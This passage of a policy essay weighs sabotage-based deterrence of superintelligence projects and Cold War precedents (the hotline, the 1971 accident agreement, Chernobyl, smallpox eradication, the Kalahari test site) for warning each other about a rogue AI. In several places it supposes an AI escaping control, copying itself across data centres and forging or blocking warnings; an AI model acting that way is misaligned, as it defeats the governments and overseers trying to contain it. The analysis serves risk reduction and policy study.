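A warning is better than doing nothing once the chance of an escape is above 2%, and sabotage is better than a warning only above 45%. But if Washington ignored warnings so often that each had only a 20% chance of working, sabotage would be better above 18%. Washington could therefore make sabotage less likely by taking warnings seriously.

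### Would China know when to act?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. The United States could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justified an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a recursion is the last possible moment to react. Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, a problem also covered in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

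Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive it would have to be. A small act of sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far.

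This is a good answer when a government is deciding whether to start a recursion. It is less convincing for accidents, because nobody decides to lose control. The threat of sabotage might persuade a laboratory to avoid a dangerous method, but it would not help the laboratory notice that a method it considered safe had failed.

### Would sabotage work?

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an earlier one if someone sabotages the training. Abecassis also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium but probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have affected. AI chips may be harder to damage on a large scale, because they come in different designs and many organisations run them. In exercises that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only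 slowed the projects and did not stop them.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident, arguing that the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Even if a rival pressed on, it would have to divert money from research to protection.

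If China is worried about domination, a delay of six months might let it catch up. If it is worried about a loss of control, the delay helps only if the Americans use the time to examine their AI. After an attack, they might instead repair the damage and then hurry to regain their lead.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Much of the dispute over MAIM comes from confusing two claims, which Delaney separates. One is a prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that people try to bring this about.

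Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps: China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70% likely), it responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figure is one researcher's judgement about a race for dominance, not an estimate of the odds that China would stop an AI from escaping. In an accident, the United States might be more willing to stop because it would be in danger too, but China would first have to find out what was happening.

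The recommendation depends on values as well as odds. Delaney notes that someone who thinks AI cannot be made safe without a long pause might accept some risk of missile strikes to get one, while someone whose greatest fear is nuclear winter would not.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's progress almost paranoidly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. A frightened state might indeed attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may feel it has to follow through, even on doubtful evidence, to keep its threats believable.

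The danger could also grow as security improves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence to racing, but warn that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, only the threat of missile strikes will remain. In their 2026 paper with Rendall, they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless AI research. They think the risk would rise if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Until then, they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That disbelief reduces the risk of war, but a government that shared it would also be less likely to notice that a rival's AI was escaping.

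### Alternatives proposed in 2026

Mazarr now proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would invest in detecting losses of control, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so a series of separate dangers seems more likely than a sudden bid for supremacy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

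A promise not to attack would make warnings easier to believe, because Washington would have less reason to treat them as ultimatums. But Mazarr also suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, which could make it harder for anyone, including the owners, to shut down an AI that had taken over those facilities. A government that followed this advice would first need reliable ways to switch off its own data centres.

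### Before, during and after an escape

MAIM is most useful before a laboratory begins a recursion, while its managers can still choose a safer method. The prospect of losing an expensive project to sabotage gives them a reason to do so. It also gives both governments a reason to negotiate inspections before any AI is out of control.

Once an AI begins to slip out of control, the same threat of attack could do harm. If Washington told Beijing about the problem, it would confirm that the project had become a target. Officials might keep quiet while they tried to fix it, and lose the time when foreign help would be most valuable. Beijing could reduce this danger by promising not to attack a project whose government had reported an accident and suspended work, but it would have to trust that Washington had really suspended it.

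After the AI has spread, sabotaging the original project would achieve little, and might injure the engineers who understood the AI best or destroy records that could help to find its copies. Threats might also fail. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an AI able to copy itself and secure its own computing power may not respond to threats of retaliation. The paper recommends close monitoring, and preparing specialist teams and resources in advance. Those teams would need access to data centres in both countries, and would be less likely to get it if the two governments had just attacked each other's facilities.

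## How Cold War rivals warned each other of accidents

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to report certain accidents to each other, even though each threatened to destroy the other. They found these promises harder to keep than to make. The threat of attack does not rule out such promises, but it might tempt a government to hide an AI accident.

### Slow letters in October 1962

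In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Their leaders bargained largely through letters that embassies had to translate and telegraph. The *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) records that a messenger brought a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October. The embassy dated its translation 7 p.m. and still had to send it to Washington. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that one of Khrushchev's messages took more than 12 hours to process. At one point President John Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

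On 28 October, Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles, without waiting for diplomats to deliver the message. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered the broadcast before the official text had reached him. A broadcast was fast, and it was believable partly because Khrushchev could not easily take it back. But neither leader could have used one to report an accident that he wanted to keep from the public.

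The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that both governments had proposed better communication between leaders earlier in 1962, but as part of plans for general disarmament. After the crisis, the United States suggested measures that the two countries could adopt one at a time. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the American proposal came in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted it on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June. The line opened on 30 August, ten months after the crisis.

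### How the hotline worked

The hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a telephone. Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace archive, quotes the historian David Kahn as saying that the main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government had to keep its end running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Messages arrived in the sender's language, and the receiving side translated them.

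The first substantive message came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and the US president, Lyndon Johnson, exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. American records, including the department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, show how long the messages took.

| Message | Sent (Washington time) | Received | Minutes |
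|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June, Johnson on a ceasefire | 10:21 a.m. | 10:43 a.m. | 22 |
| 6 June, Kosygin's answer | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 p.m. | 3 |
| 8 June, Kosygin on Israeli withdrawal | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 a.m. | 27 |
| 8 June, Johnson on an attacked ship | 11:17 a.m. | 11:24 a.m. | 7 |
| 10 June, Kosygin's threat to intervene | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 a.m. | 4 |
| 10 June, Johnson as the fighting ended | 11:58 a.m. | 11:59 a.m. | 1 |

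People usually caused longer delays than the machines did. On 6 June, Kosygin took about eight hours to answer the message Johnson sent that morning. In the meantime, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, whom Kosygin had not kept informed, accepted a simple ceasefire, although Kosygin wanted one that also required Israel to withdraw. That evening, Johnson approved another message, but it was not sent for another 38 minutes.

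### One warning and one threat

The hotline worked best on 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American ship off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet sent carrier aircraft to defend it, and Moscow might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently attacked the ship by mistake and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Within an hour Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, recalled that the warning had made a big impression on the Russians, according to documents reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

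Kosygin could check part of what Johnson told him, because Soviet ships had been shadowing the American carriers since 2 June. When Egypt accused American carrier aircraft of bombing it, Johnson reminded Kosygin that Moscow knew where the carriers were and asked him to correct the Egyptians. He did so in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, two days before the attack on the Liberty. Egypt's accusation made Johnson's warning of 8 June risky, because he was now admitting that carrier aircraft were flying towards the Egyptian coast.

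The warning was not entirely accurate. The fleet commander had authorised the pilots to destroy the attackers if necessary, and at 10:40 he had ordered the aircraft back. Johnson's message, sent 37 minutes later, mentioned neither order. It also called the Liberty an auxiliary ship, without saying that it was there to gather intelligence. The message reached Moscow nearly three and a half hours after the attack began. Transmission took only seven minutes, and the Americans spent most of the rest finding out what had happened and deciding what to do.

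On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten Soviet action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting in Syria within hours. Johnson replied that Israel had promised a ceasefire and believed the firing had stopped. Kosygin answered that this was untrue and that he was in constant contact with Damascus. Johnson's advisers suspected he was right but could not easily check, because the United States had no way to reach the Syrian government. Johnson kept his messages calm but sent the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, where Soviet submarines would see it. Tension eased after a televised meeting of the UN Security Council showed that Israel had accepted ceasefire arrangements.

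Each leader could learn from the hotline what the other claimed, but needed other evidence to judge whether the claim was true. Miller points out that a dishonest government could use a hotline to deceive, and that American leaders later used this one to pressure Moscow over the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### A duty to report the unexplained

The hotline gave each leader a way to warn the other but did not oblige either to use it. The two governments added an obligation on 30 September 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) traces it to talks on limiting nuclear weapons, which showed that both sides were worried about accidental war. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland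 in 1968, but no new crisis between the two countries forced them to act.

Under Article 2, each country must notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 requires immediate notice if missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that go beyond the launching country's territory towards the other country. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline.

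This is the closest precedent for a duty to report a loss of control over an AI. The word "unexplained" is especially useful because it means a government doesn't have to know the cause before it reports an incident. A laboratory that saw one of its models copying itself to outside servers might need weeks to find out why, and a duty to report only after that would come too late. Article 3 also applies to a government that notices something strange it didn't cause, as a country would if an unknown AI attacked its networks.

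Keeping the promise could be dangerous. A government that reported an unauthorised launch would admit that it had lost control of its weapons, and one that reported interference with its warning system might reveal that it could not detect an incoming attack. The agreement has no inspections or penalties, and each government decides for itself whether an incident could lead to war.

Two false alarms show what governments could decide not to report to each other. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter five days later, after the story had reached the press. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistakenly reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Moscow did not tell Washington, and the public learned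 of it only in the 1990s. Either government could have argued that it had no duty to report the alarm because its officers had recognised the mistake in time. An AI company that stopped an AI's escape at the last moment could make the same argument, although its rival might urgently need to know how close the AI had come to escaping.

The duty to announce missile launches was easier to keep. The other country could watch the missile and check whether the notice was accurate, so each correct notice gave it a little more reason to believe the next. The early rules covered only some launches, but in the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (U.S. State Department, 1988), the United States and the Soviet Union extended them to strategic ballistic missiles fired from land and from submarines.

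By then the United States and the Soviet Union had also set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to handle such notices. Staff contact each other every two hours to test the line, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have proved their worth but concede that their contribution is hard to measure, since nobody can know how many wars the messages prevented.

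### Two navies compare notes

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and their aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. An American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed near an American carrier a year later. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It required crews to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks, and it required several days' notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies agreed to meet regularly to review what had gone wrong.

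Both crews had usually seen the same encounter and could bring photographs, which made it harder to invent a story. An admiral who admitted that a captain had been reckless risked some embarrassment, but the meetings were private and the others there were sailors who knew how such things happen. The navies kept meeting through most of the political quarrels of the 1980s.

American naval officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. The agreement probably helped, though relations were already improving when it began. Some incidents still occurred. A Soviet submarine collided with the carrier Kitty Hawk in 1984, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. A similar agreement on AI might have American and Chinese technical staff review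 small failures together every year, so that they would know each other before a large one happened. Each side would first have to share records that no outsider had seen.

### Chernobyl

None of these arrangements obliged the Soviet Union to report an accident at a civilian power station. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. About 36 hours later, the authorities began to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant, but they still had not announced the accident to the world.

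On Monday morning, a worker passing a detector set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor and sent most of the staff away. Then other stations reported high readings. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged reactor, not a bomb, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow and were told that nobody knew of an accident. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences saying that there had been an accident and a reactor was damaged. Gorbachev did not address the country about it until 14 May.

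Moscow said little partly because it did not know how severe the accident was. The plant's instruments could not measure the highest radiation levels, and its managers passed on readings that were far too low. Officials at every level also had reasons not to ask, because the Soviet state had hidden earlier nuclear accidents, including a major explosion of radioactive waste in the Urals in 1957, and people who reported bad news could expect blame. The leadership feared panic at home and propaganda abroad, but its silence made the propaganda worse. One Western news agency reported 2,000 deaths while Moscow was saying almost nothing.

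Sweden's measurements persuaded other governments because anyone downwind could repeat them. The Soviet Union won back some trust in August 1986, when its scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually detailed account of the accident. But they still blamed the operators and said too little about serious flaws in the reactor's design, which other Soviet reactors shared. As with the Liberty, the sender told enough of the truth to be useful but left out what it most wanted to hide. An AI laboratory might similarly report that a model had escaped but not that its other models had the same fault.

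Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. A country must immediately report an accident, including its time, place and nature, if radioactive material could cross a border and endanger another state. Governments may also report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the convention does not require them to.

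In autumn 2017, with the convention in force, countries again learned of a release from their own instruments. Monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear complex was responsible, and no government reported an accident. The amounts over Europe were too small to be dangerous, so the convention's duty to notify may not have applied.

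### Accidents that cannot lie

Swedish scientists could trace the Chernobyl radiation by working backwards from the wind because it came from one place. Copies of an AI could be running in many countries, and investigators who recognised the model would learn who had trained it but not where all the copies were. An honest warning that named one data centre could therefore seriously mislead other countries about where the AI was running.

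Ownership would be harder to settle too. The 1971 agreement makes the country whose weapon is involved responsible for containing an accident. If a Chinese company released a model for anyone to download, a group in a third country modified it, and it escaped on American servers, each of the three governments could argue that the responsibility lay with another country. A rule like Article 3, which requires whichever government notices first to report it, would leave less room for that dispute. The owner might also not know about the escape, so an outsider's evidence would be even more important than Sweden's was.

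A quick warning matters more when the danger is growing. An accidental nuclear explosion would be over in an instant, and fallout spreads but doesn't copy itself, whereas a rogue AI could. If an AI doubled its number of copies every six hours, the number would grow by about half in the time Johnson's warning took to reach Moscow after the attack on the Liberty, and more than 2,000-fold in the time between the explosion at Chernobyl and the Soviet statement.

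The greatest difference is that a rogue AI might block or forge warnings, as some players in RAND's exercise feared. The damaged reactor at Chernobyl could not alter the readings at Forsmark or send a false denial from Moscow. An AI could also read investigators' messages to each other and change its plans. Identity was already a problem on the hotline at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967, when the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. His first message addressed the premier as "Comrade Kosygin", because American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts for the proper form. The Russians wondered whether Johnson was mocking them. This small misunderstanding arose between operators who trusted each other, and an AI that could imitate either side might cause a much more serious one.

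Passwords exchanged in person and envoys who already know each other would make forgery harder. But some of the evidence that helped in 1967 came from outside the hotline, from ships and a televised meeting. An AI that could fake video and tamper with sensors would leave officials fewer such sources to trust. They might have to send people to look at a machine, which takes hours and requires the host country's permission.

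The balance of power may affect how willing governments are to promise each other warnings. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the American lead in AI with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. None of the arrangements described here dates from those years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline only after both had nuclear arsenals and had come close to using them. A country that believes it is far ahead in AI may see less reason to promise its rival warnings, even though its own laboratories would then be the most likely source of a dangerous escape.

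## When the Cold War rivals acted together against a common danger

The hotline and the accident agreements dealt with dangers that the United States and the Soviet Union posed to each other. The two countries also worked together against smallpox, which threatened people everywhere, and against a suspected nuclear test by South Africa. They remained rivals throughout. The Soviet Union supplied most of the smallpox vaccine while its army was making the virus into a weapon. It also publicly accused the United States of helping South Africa build a bomb while privately asking for American help to stop the test.

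### Seven years to agree on smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. The disease killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, a history of the campaign against it. In 1953, the first head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed eradicating smallpox, but according to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*, the United States thought this too expensive and the Soviet Union was boycotting the WHO.

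In May 1958, soon after the Soviet Union returned, its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, again proposed eradicating smallpox. His argument was mainly about cost. The Soviet Union had wiped out the disease at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year, so it had to keep vaccinating. Other countries free of smallpox had the same problem, and a joint campaign would cost them all less than vaccinating for ever. Zhdanov offered 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that could withstand hot climates.

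The United States was unenthusiastic about the smallpox proposal, which it saw as a Soviet project. It was paying for much of a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviet Union had no role. Works in Progress' *The story of Viktor Zhdanov* describes a unanimous vote for the proposal, while *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes a majority vote and intense diplomatic negotiations. For several years the smallpox programme had a budget of $100,000 to $200,000, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff for all the affected countries.

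By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Johnson's advisers wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that the United States believed in international cooperation. That May, Johnson promised to help end smallpox by 1975.

The intensified campaign began in 1967, nine years after Zhdanov's proposal. Smallpox was then killing about two million people a year. If the toll was similar throughout those nine years, about 18 million people died. An earlier start would have saved only some of them, since the campaign took a decade.

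### Soviet vaccine and American money

The Soviet Union donated nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses used in the smallpox campaign, and the United States donated about 190 million. Manela puts the total cost at $98 million. About a third of that came from the WHO and other international organisations, to which the United States was the largest donor, and the US government paid another $25 million directly. *Smallpox Eradication*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, puts total American spending at $32 million and counts more than 100 American technical staff. Most of the 150,000 or more field workers came from the affected countries.

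Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran the campaign from Geneva. Soviet officials had wanted a Russian in the job because the campaign had been their idea. They later told Henderson that they had checked him out and decided he was honest and a good scientist. When some batches of Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Henderson told his Soviet colleagues privately so that they could fix the problem without embarrassment. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples. Manela warns that the records show a more fragile relationship than Henderson described.

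The campaign required little trust between the two governments because staff could test the vaccine and everyone could see whether cases were falling. After approving the work, leaders in Washington and Moscow mostly ignored it, so health officials could settle disputes among themselves.

The original plan was to vaccinate everyone in the affected countries. When this proved impractical, teams searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, Ali Maow Maalin, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the WHO's member states accepted its finding in May 1980.

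Historians say both countries took part for rather selfish reasons. The United States had been spending $15–20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, so its whole contribution equalled about two years of that spending. One American official also told an audience at home that disease and poverty were the best breeding place for communism. The Soviet Union wanted to protect its borders and show off its record in public health. Manela also points to a belief in scientific progress shared by officials on both sides, and thinks the WHO was useful because it could take the credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

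This is encouraging for a joint response to a rogue AI, because Washington and Beijing would not need to like each other or agree on why they were acting. But the savings Zhdanov described were available in 1958, and the United States took seven years to act on them. The campaign also did not weaken either country relative to the other. Vaccine and a few million dollars made no difference to the military balance, whereas switching off data centres would change it.

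### The weapon that the campaign did not reveal

The Soviet army had been developing smallpox as a weapon at Zagorsk, near Moscow, since the late 1940s. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the army kept a stockpile of about 20 tons. He said its preferred strain came from India, where a Soviet medical team had gone to help fight the disease. Other evidence confirms that the programme existed, but Alibek is the main source for the size of the stockpile. In the 1970s Zhdanov himself chaired a secret council that guided Soviet research on new biological weapons.

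In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. The authorities quarantined the town and vaccinated nearly 50,000 people, but they did not tell the WHO, although international rules required them to. The first patient had been on a research ship that sailed near an island where the army tested biological weapons. In 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, said that a test on the island had caused the outbreak. Some specialists think the first patient may instead have caught the disease naturally when the ship called at a port.

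Henderson's teams could search villages for cases, but they had no right to enter Soviet military laboratories. The 1979 certificate was correct that smallpox had stopped spreading among people, but it did not cover virus that an army might have in storage. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections. Western governments learned how large the Soviet weapons programme was only when scientists began to defect in 1989. Russia and the United States kept official stocks of the virus after eradication, and The Moscow Times (2011) reported that governments had been arguing for 25 years about when to destroy them.

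Neither superpower could make a deal with the smallpox virus, but the Soviet Union developed it as a weapon to use against the United States. The success of the eradication campaign made that weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people once they no longer feared smallpox.

A government might treat a rogue AI the same way, helping to shut it down everywhere else while secretly keeping a copy. It would have a good excuse, since researchers would need a copy to learn how to detect others. A model takes up far less space than a stockpile of virus, so a rival would have little hope of finding the copy. The stored file would be as harmless as a frozen virus until somebody ran it, but a government that ran it for study or as a weapon would risk a second escape.

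### A disease that could not hide

Like a rogue AI, smallpox copied itself, crossed borders, and could return from a single surviving pocket, so no country could stay safe for long by acting alone. The campaign's shift from mass vaccination to containing each outbreak may also be relevant. If investigators could find every copy of an AI, governments might need to isolate only the machines near each one, which would be far less disruptive than shutting down whole networks.

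That method worked because smallpox was unusually easy to find. Nearly everyone without immunity who caught it developed symptoms, only people with symptoms passed it on, and it had no animal hosts. A good vaccine had existed since 1796. The malaria campaign failed despite American backing and much more money. Mosquitoes carried the parasite from person to person, and they became resistant to the insecticide used against them. A rogue AI that hid on ordinary devices and adapted to attempts to remove it would be more like malaria than smallpox, and it would probably spread much faster than either.

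### A suspected test site in the Kalahari

In 1977 the two superpowers had only weeks to respond to a possible nuclear test in South Africa. On 30 July a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a test site in the Kalahari Desert. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) dates four more satellite passes to 6 August. According to the Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa*, a South African naval officer spying for Moscow confirmed what the pictures showed.

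Brezhnev then wrote to President Carter, asking for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging (National Security Archive, *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977*, 2023). The Soviet Union also warned Britain, France and West Germany.

| Date in 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | A Soviet satellite photographs the site |
| 8 August | Brezhnev writes to the British prime minister, James Callaghan |
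| 10 August | A draft American reply states that Washington has no evidence of a planned test |
| 13 August | State Department officials judge that the site is probably for nuclear tests |
| 15 August | Carter tells Brezhnev that American reconnaissance has confirmed the Soviet reports |
| 19 August | The American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, writes to South Africa about the evidence |
| 26 August | South Africa tells its embassies that it will not test any nuclear explosive |

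The draft reply, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (Christopher, 1977), asked Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and layout so that Washington could judge for itself. Within days the United States had its own pictures. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the Americans appear to have had similar images before Brezhnev wrote, which seems to contradict the draft. Both accounts could be true if a satellite had photographed the site before any analyst recognised it.

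The other governments depended more on what Washington told them. A cable in the U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977) notes that France cited American evidence when it approached South Africa, and invites Britain to do the same. Only the two superpowers could check the facts with their own satellites. Because they were rivals, their agreement was more convincing than agreement between two allies would have been.

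### How the pressure worked

*The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (Farley, 1977) sets out the State Department's plan to ask France to join the United States in demanding an inspection. The two countries were South Africa's main suppliers of nuclear equipment. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. South Africa would have only a few days to answer, partly because it might use any extra time to disguise the site. Washington might let South Africa dismantle the site without admitting what it was for, provided South Africa also promised not to test, accepted inspections of its nuclear plants and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

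The U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable of 22 August, reports that American officials asked for assurances that South Africa had no plans for nuclear explosives, that the site was not for testing them, and that no test would take place. Vance (1977) explained the American evidence in *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*, and the US ambassador passed on Carter's warning that a test would have "most serious consequences" for relations. A week later the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) told its embassies that the country had no intention of developing a weapon.

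In *Assessment of South African Intentions to Test a Nuclear Device*, Brzezinski (1977) told Carter that American intelligence agencies saw no credible Western threat that would deter South Africa once it had decided to test, and no foreseeable circumstances in which it would give up its weapons programme. South Africa did call off the test, but it kept the programme for the next twelve years. The Wilson Center notes that the open record contains little about exactly what Washington and Moscow threatened, so it is hard to know which threat mattered most, or whether discovery alone would have stopped the test.

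### A cancelled rehearsal and a later bomb

Neither superpower knew that South Africa had no enriched uranium for a bomb and so could not yet have produced a nuclear explosion. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, explains that South Africa planned to lower a device into the shaft as a rehearsal, probably with depleted uranium, which could not explode. Kelley, who inspected the programme for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1993, dates the rehearsal to September 1977. Barletta and Ellington date it to August, with a real test to follow in 1978. The warning therefore came months before it was needed, although everyone acted as if a test might be weeks away.

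A South African official told Kelley that a small plane flew over the site and that the order to leave came the next evening. Staff dismantled the site overnight and buried equipment in case foreign inspectors came. About eight months after the discovery, the CIA's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* judged that South Africa had probably suspended its plans for a test, but said American agencies were still "far from certain" what the country was doing.

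South Africa then built the bomb. Its enrichment plant produced its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium in January 1978. That April the defence minister, P. W. Botha, approved a strategy for using the weapons if South Africa's territory came under threat. The government would first consider privately telling countries such as the United States about its bombs, hoping they would intervene. If they did not, it would consider a public demonstration, perhaps an underground test. By the end of the 1980s South Africa had six complete devices, five of them deliverable by aircraft, and parts of a seventh. Engineers made most of them in a building hidden inside a vehicle testing centre. In 1988 South Africa reopened one of the Kalahari shafts to make sure it could still carry out a test.

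South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons in 1990 and 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence only in 1993. The change came from inside the country, where de Klerk had decided that ending South Africa's isolation would require giving up both apartheid and the bomb.

### Who paid, and who might have gained

The Soviet Union gave up very little by sending its warning. South Africa was fighting Soviet allies in Angola, so Moscow had good reason to want the South African bomb stopped. But the warning did reveal something about Soviet satellites. According to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, an American intelligence official concluded from it that Moscow had begun using better cameras.

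Moscow also tried to take advantage of the affair. TASS, the Soviet news agency, accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa to build nuclear weapons, shortly before an international conference against apartheid opened in Lagos. A British file summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023) highlights this timing. In the draft reply to Brezhnev, American officials complained that Moscow had issued a press statement while raising such a serious matter. They still checked the claim, and White House officials later praised the reasonable tone of Brezhnev's private message.

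The United States had more to lose, because it was threatening an anti-communist government whose help it wanted in negotiations over Rhodesia and Namibia. It might have gained something by quietly tolerating a South African bomb, and Botha's strategy depended on the hope that a bomb would draw the Americans in. Washington chose not to tolerate one, partly because stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was one of Carter's priorities. A less flattering explanation is that both superpowers benefited from keeping the number of nuclear states small.

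Even so, they did not necessarily agree on what to do. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports a claim by Dieter Gerhardt, a Soviet spy in South Africa, that in 1976 Moscow asked for American help to stop the programme and considered attacking the enrichment plant. American officials reportedly rejected an attack. This account rests largely on Gerhardt's recollection, but if it is true, both governments were worried about the programme a year before they agreed on how to respond.

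### A danger that belonged to neither rival

The Kalahari episode would be most relevant if an AI escaped in a third country, or if a third country sheltered one. China might notice first and warn the United States, perhaps while blaming American companies in public. Washington could ignore the propaganda and look for the AI's traffic on its own networks, much as it looked for the test site with its own satellites. Washington would find it harder to do this calmly if the AI had come from an American laboratory, because the warning would then be an accusation that it had reason to deny.

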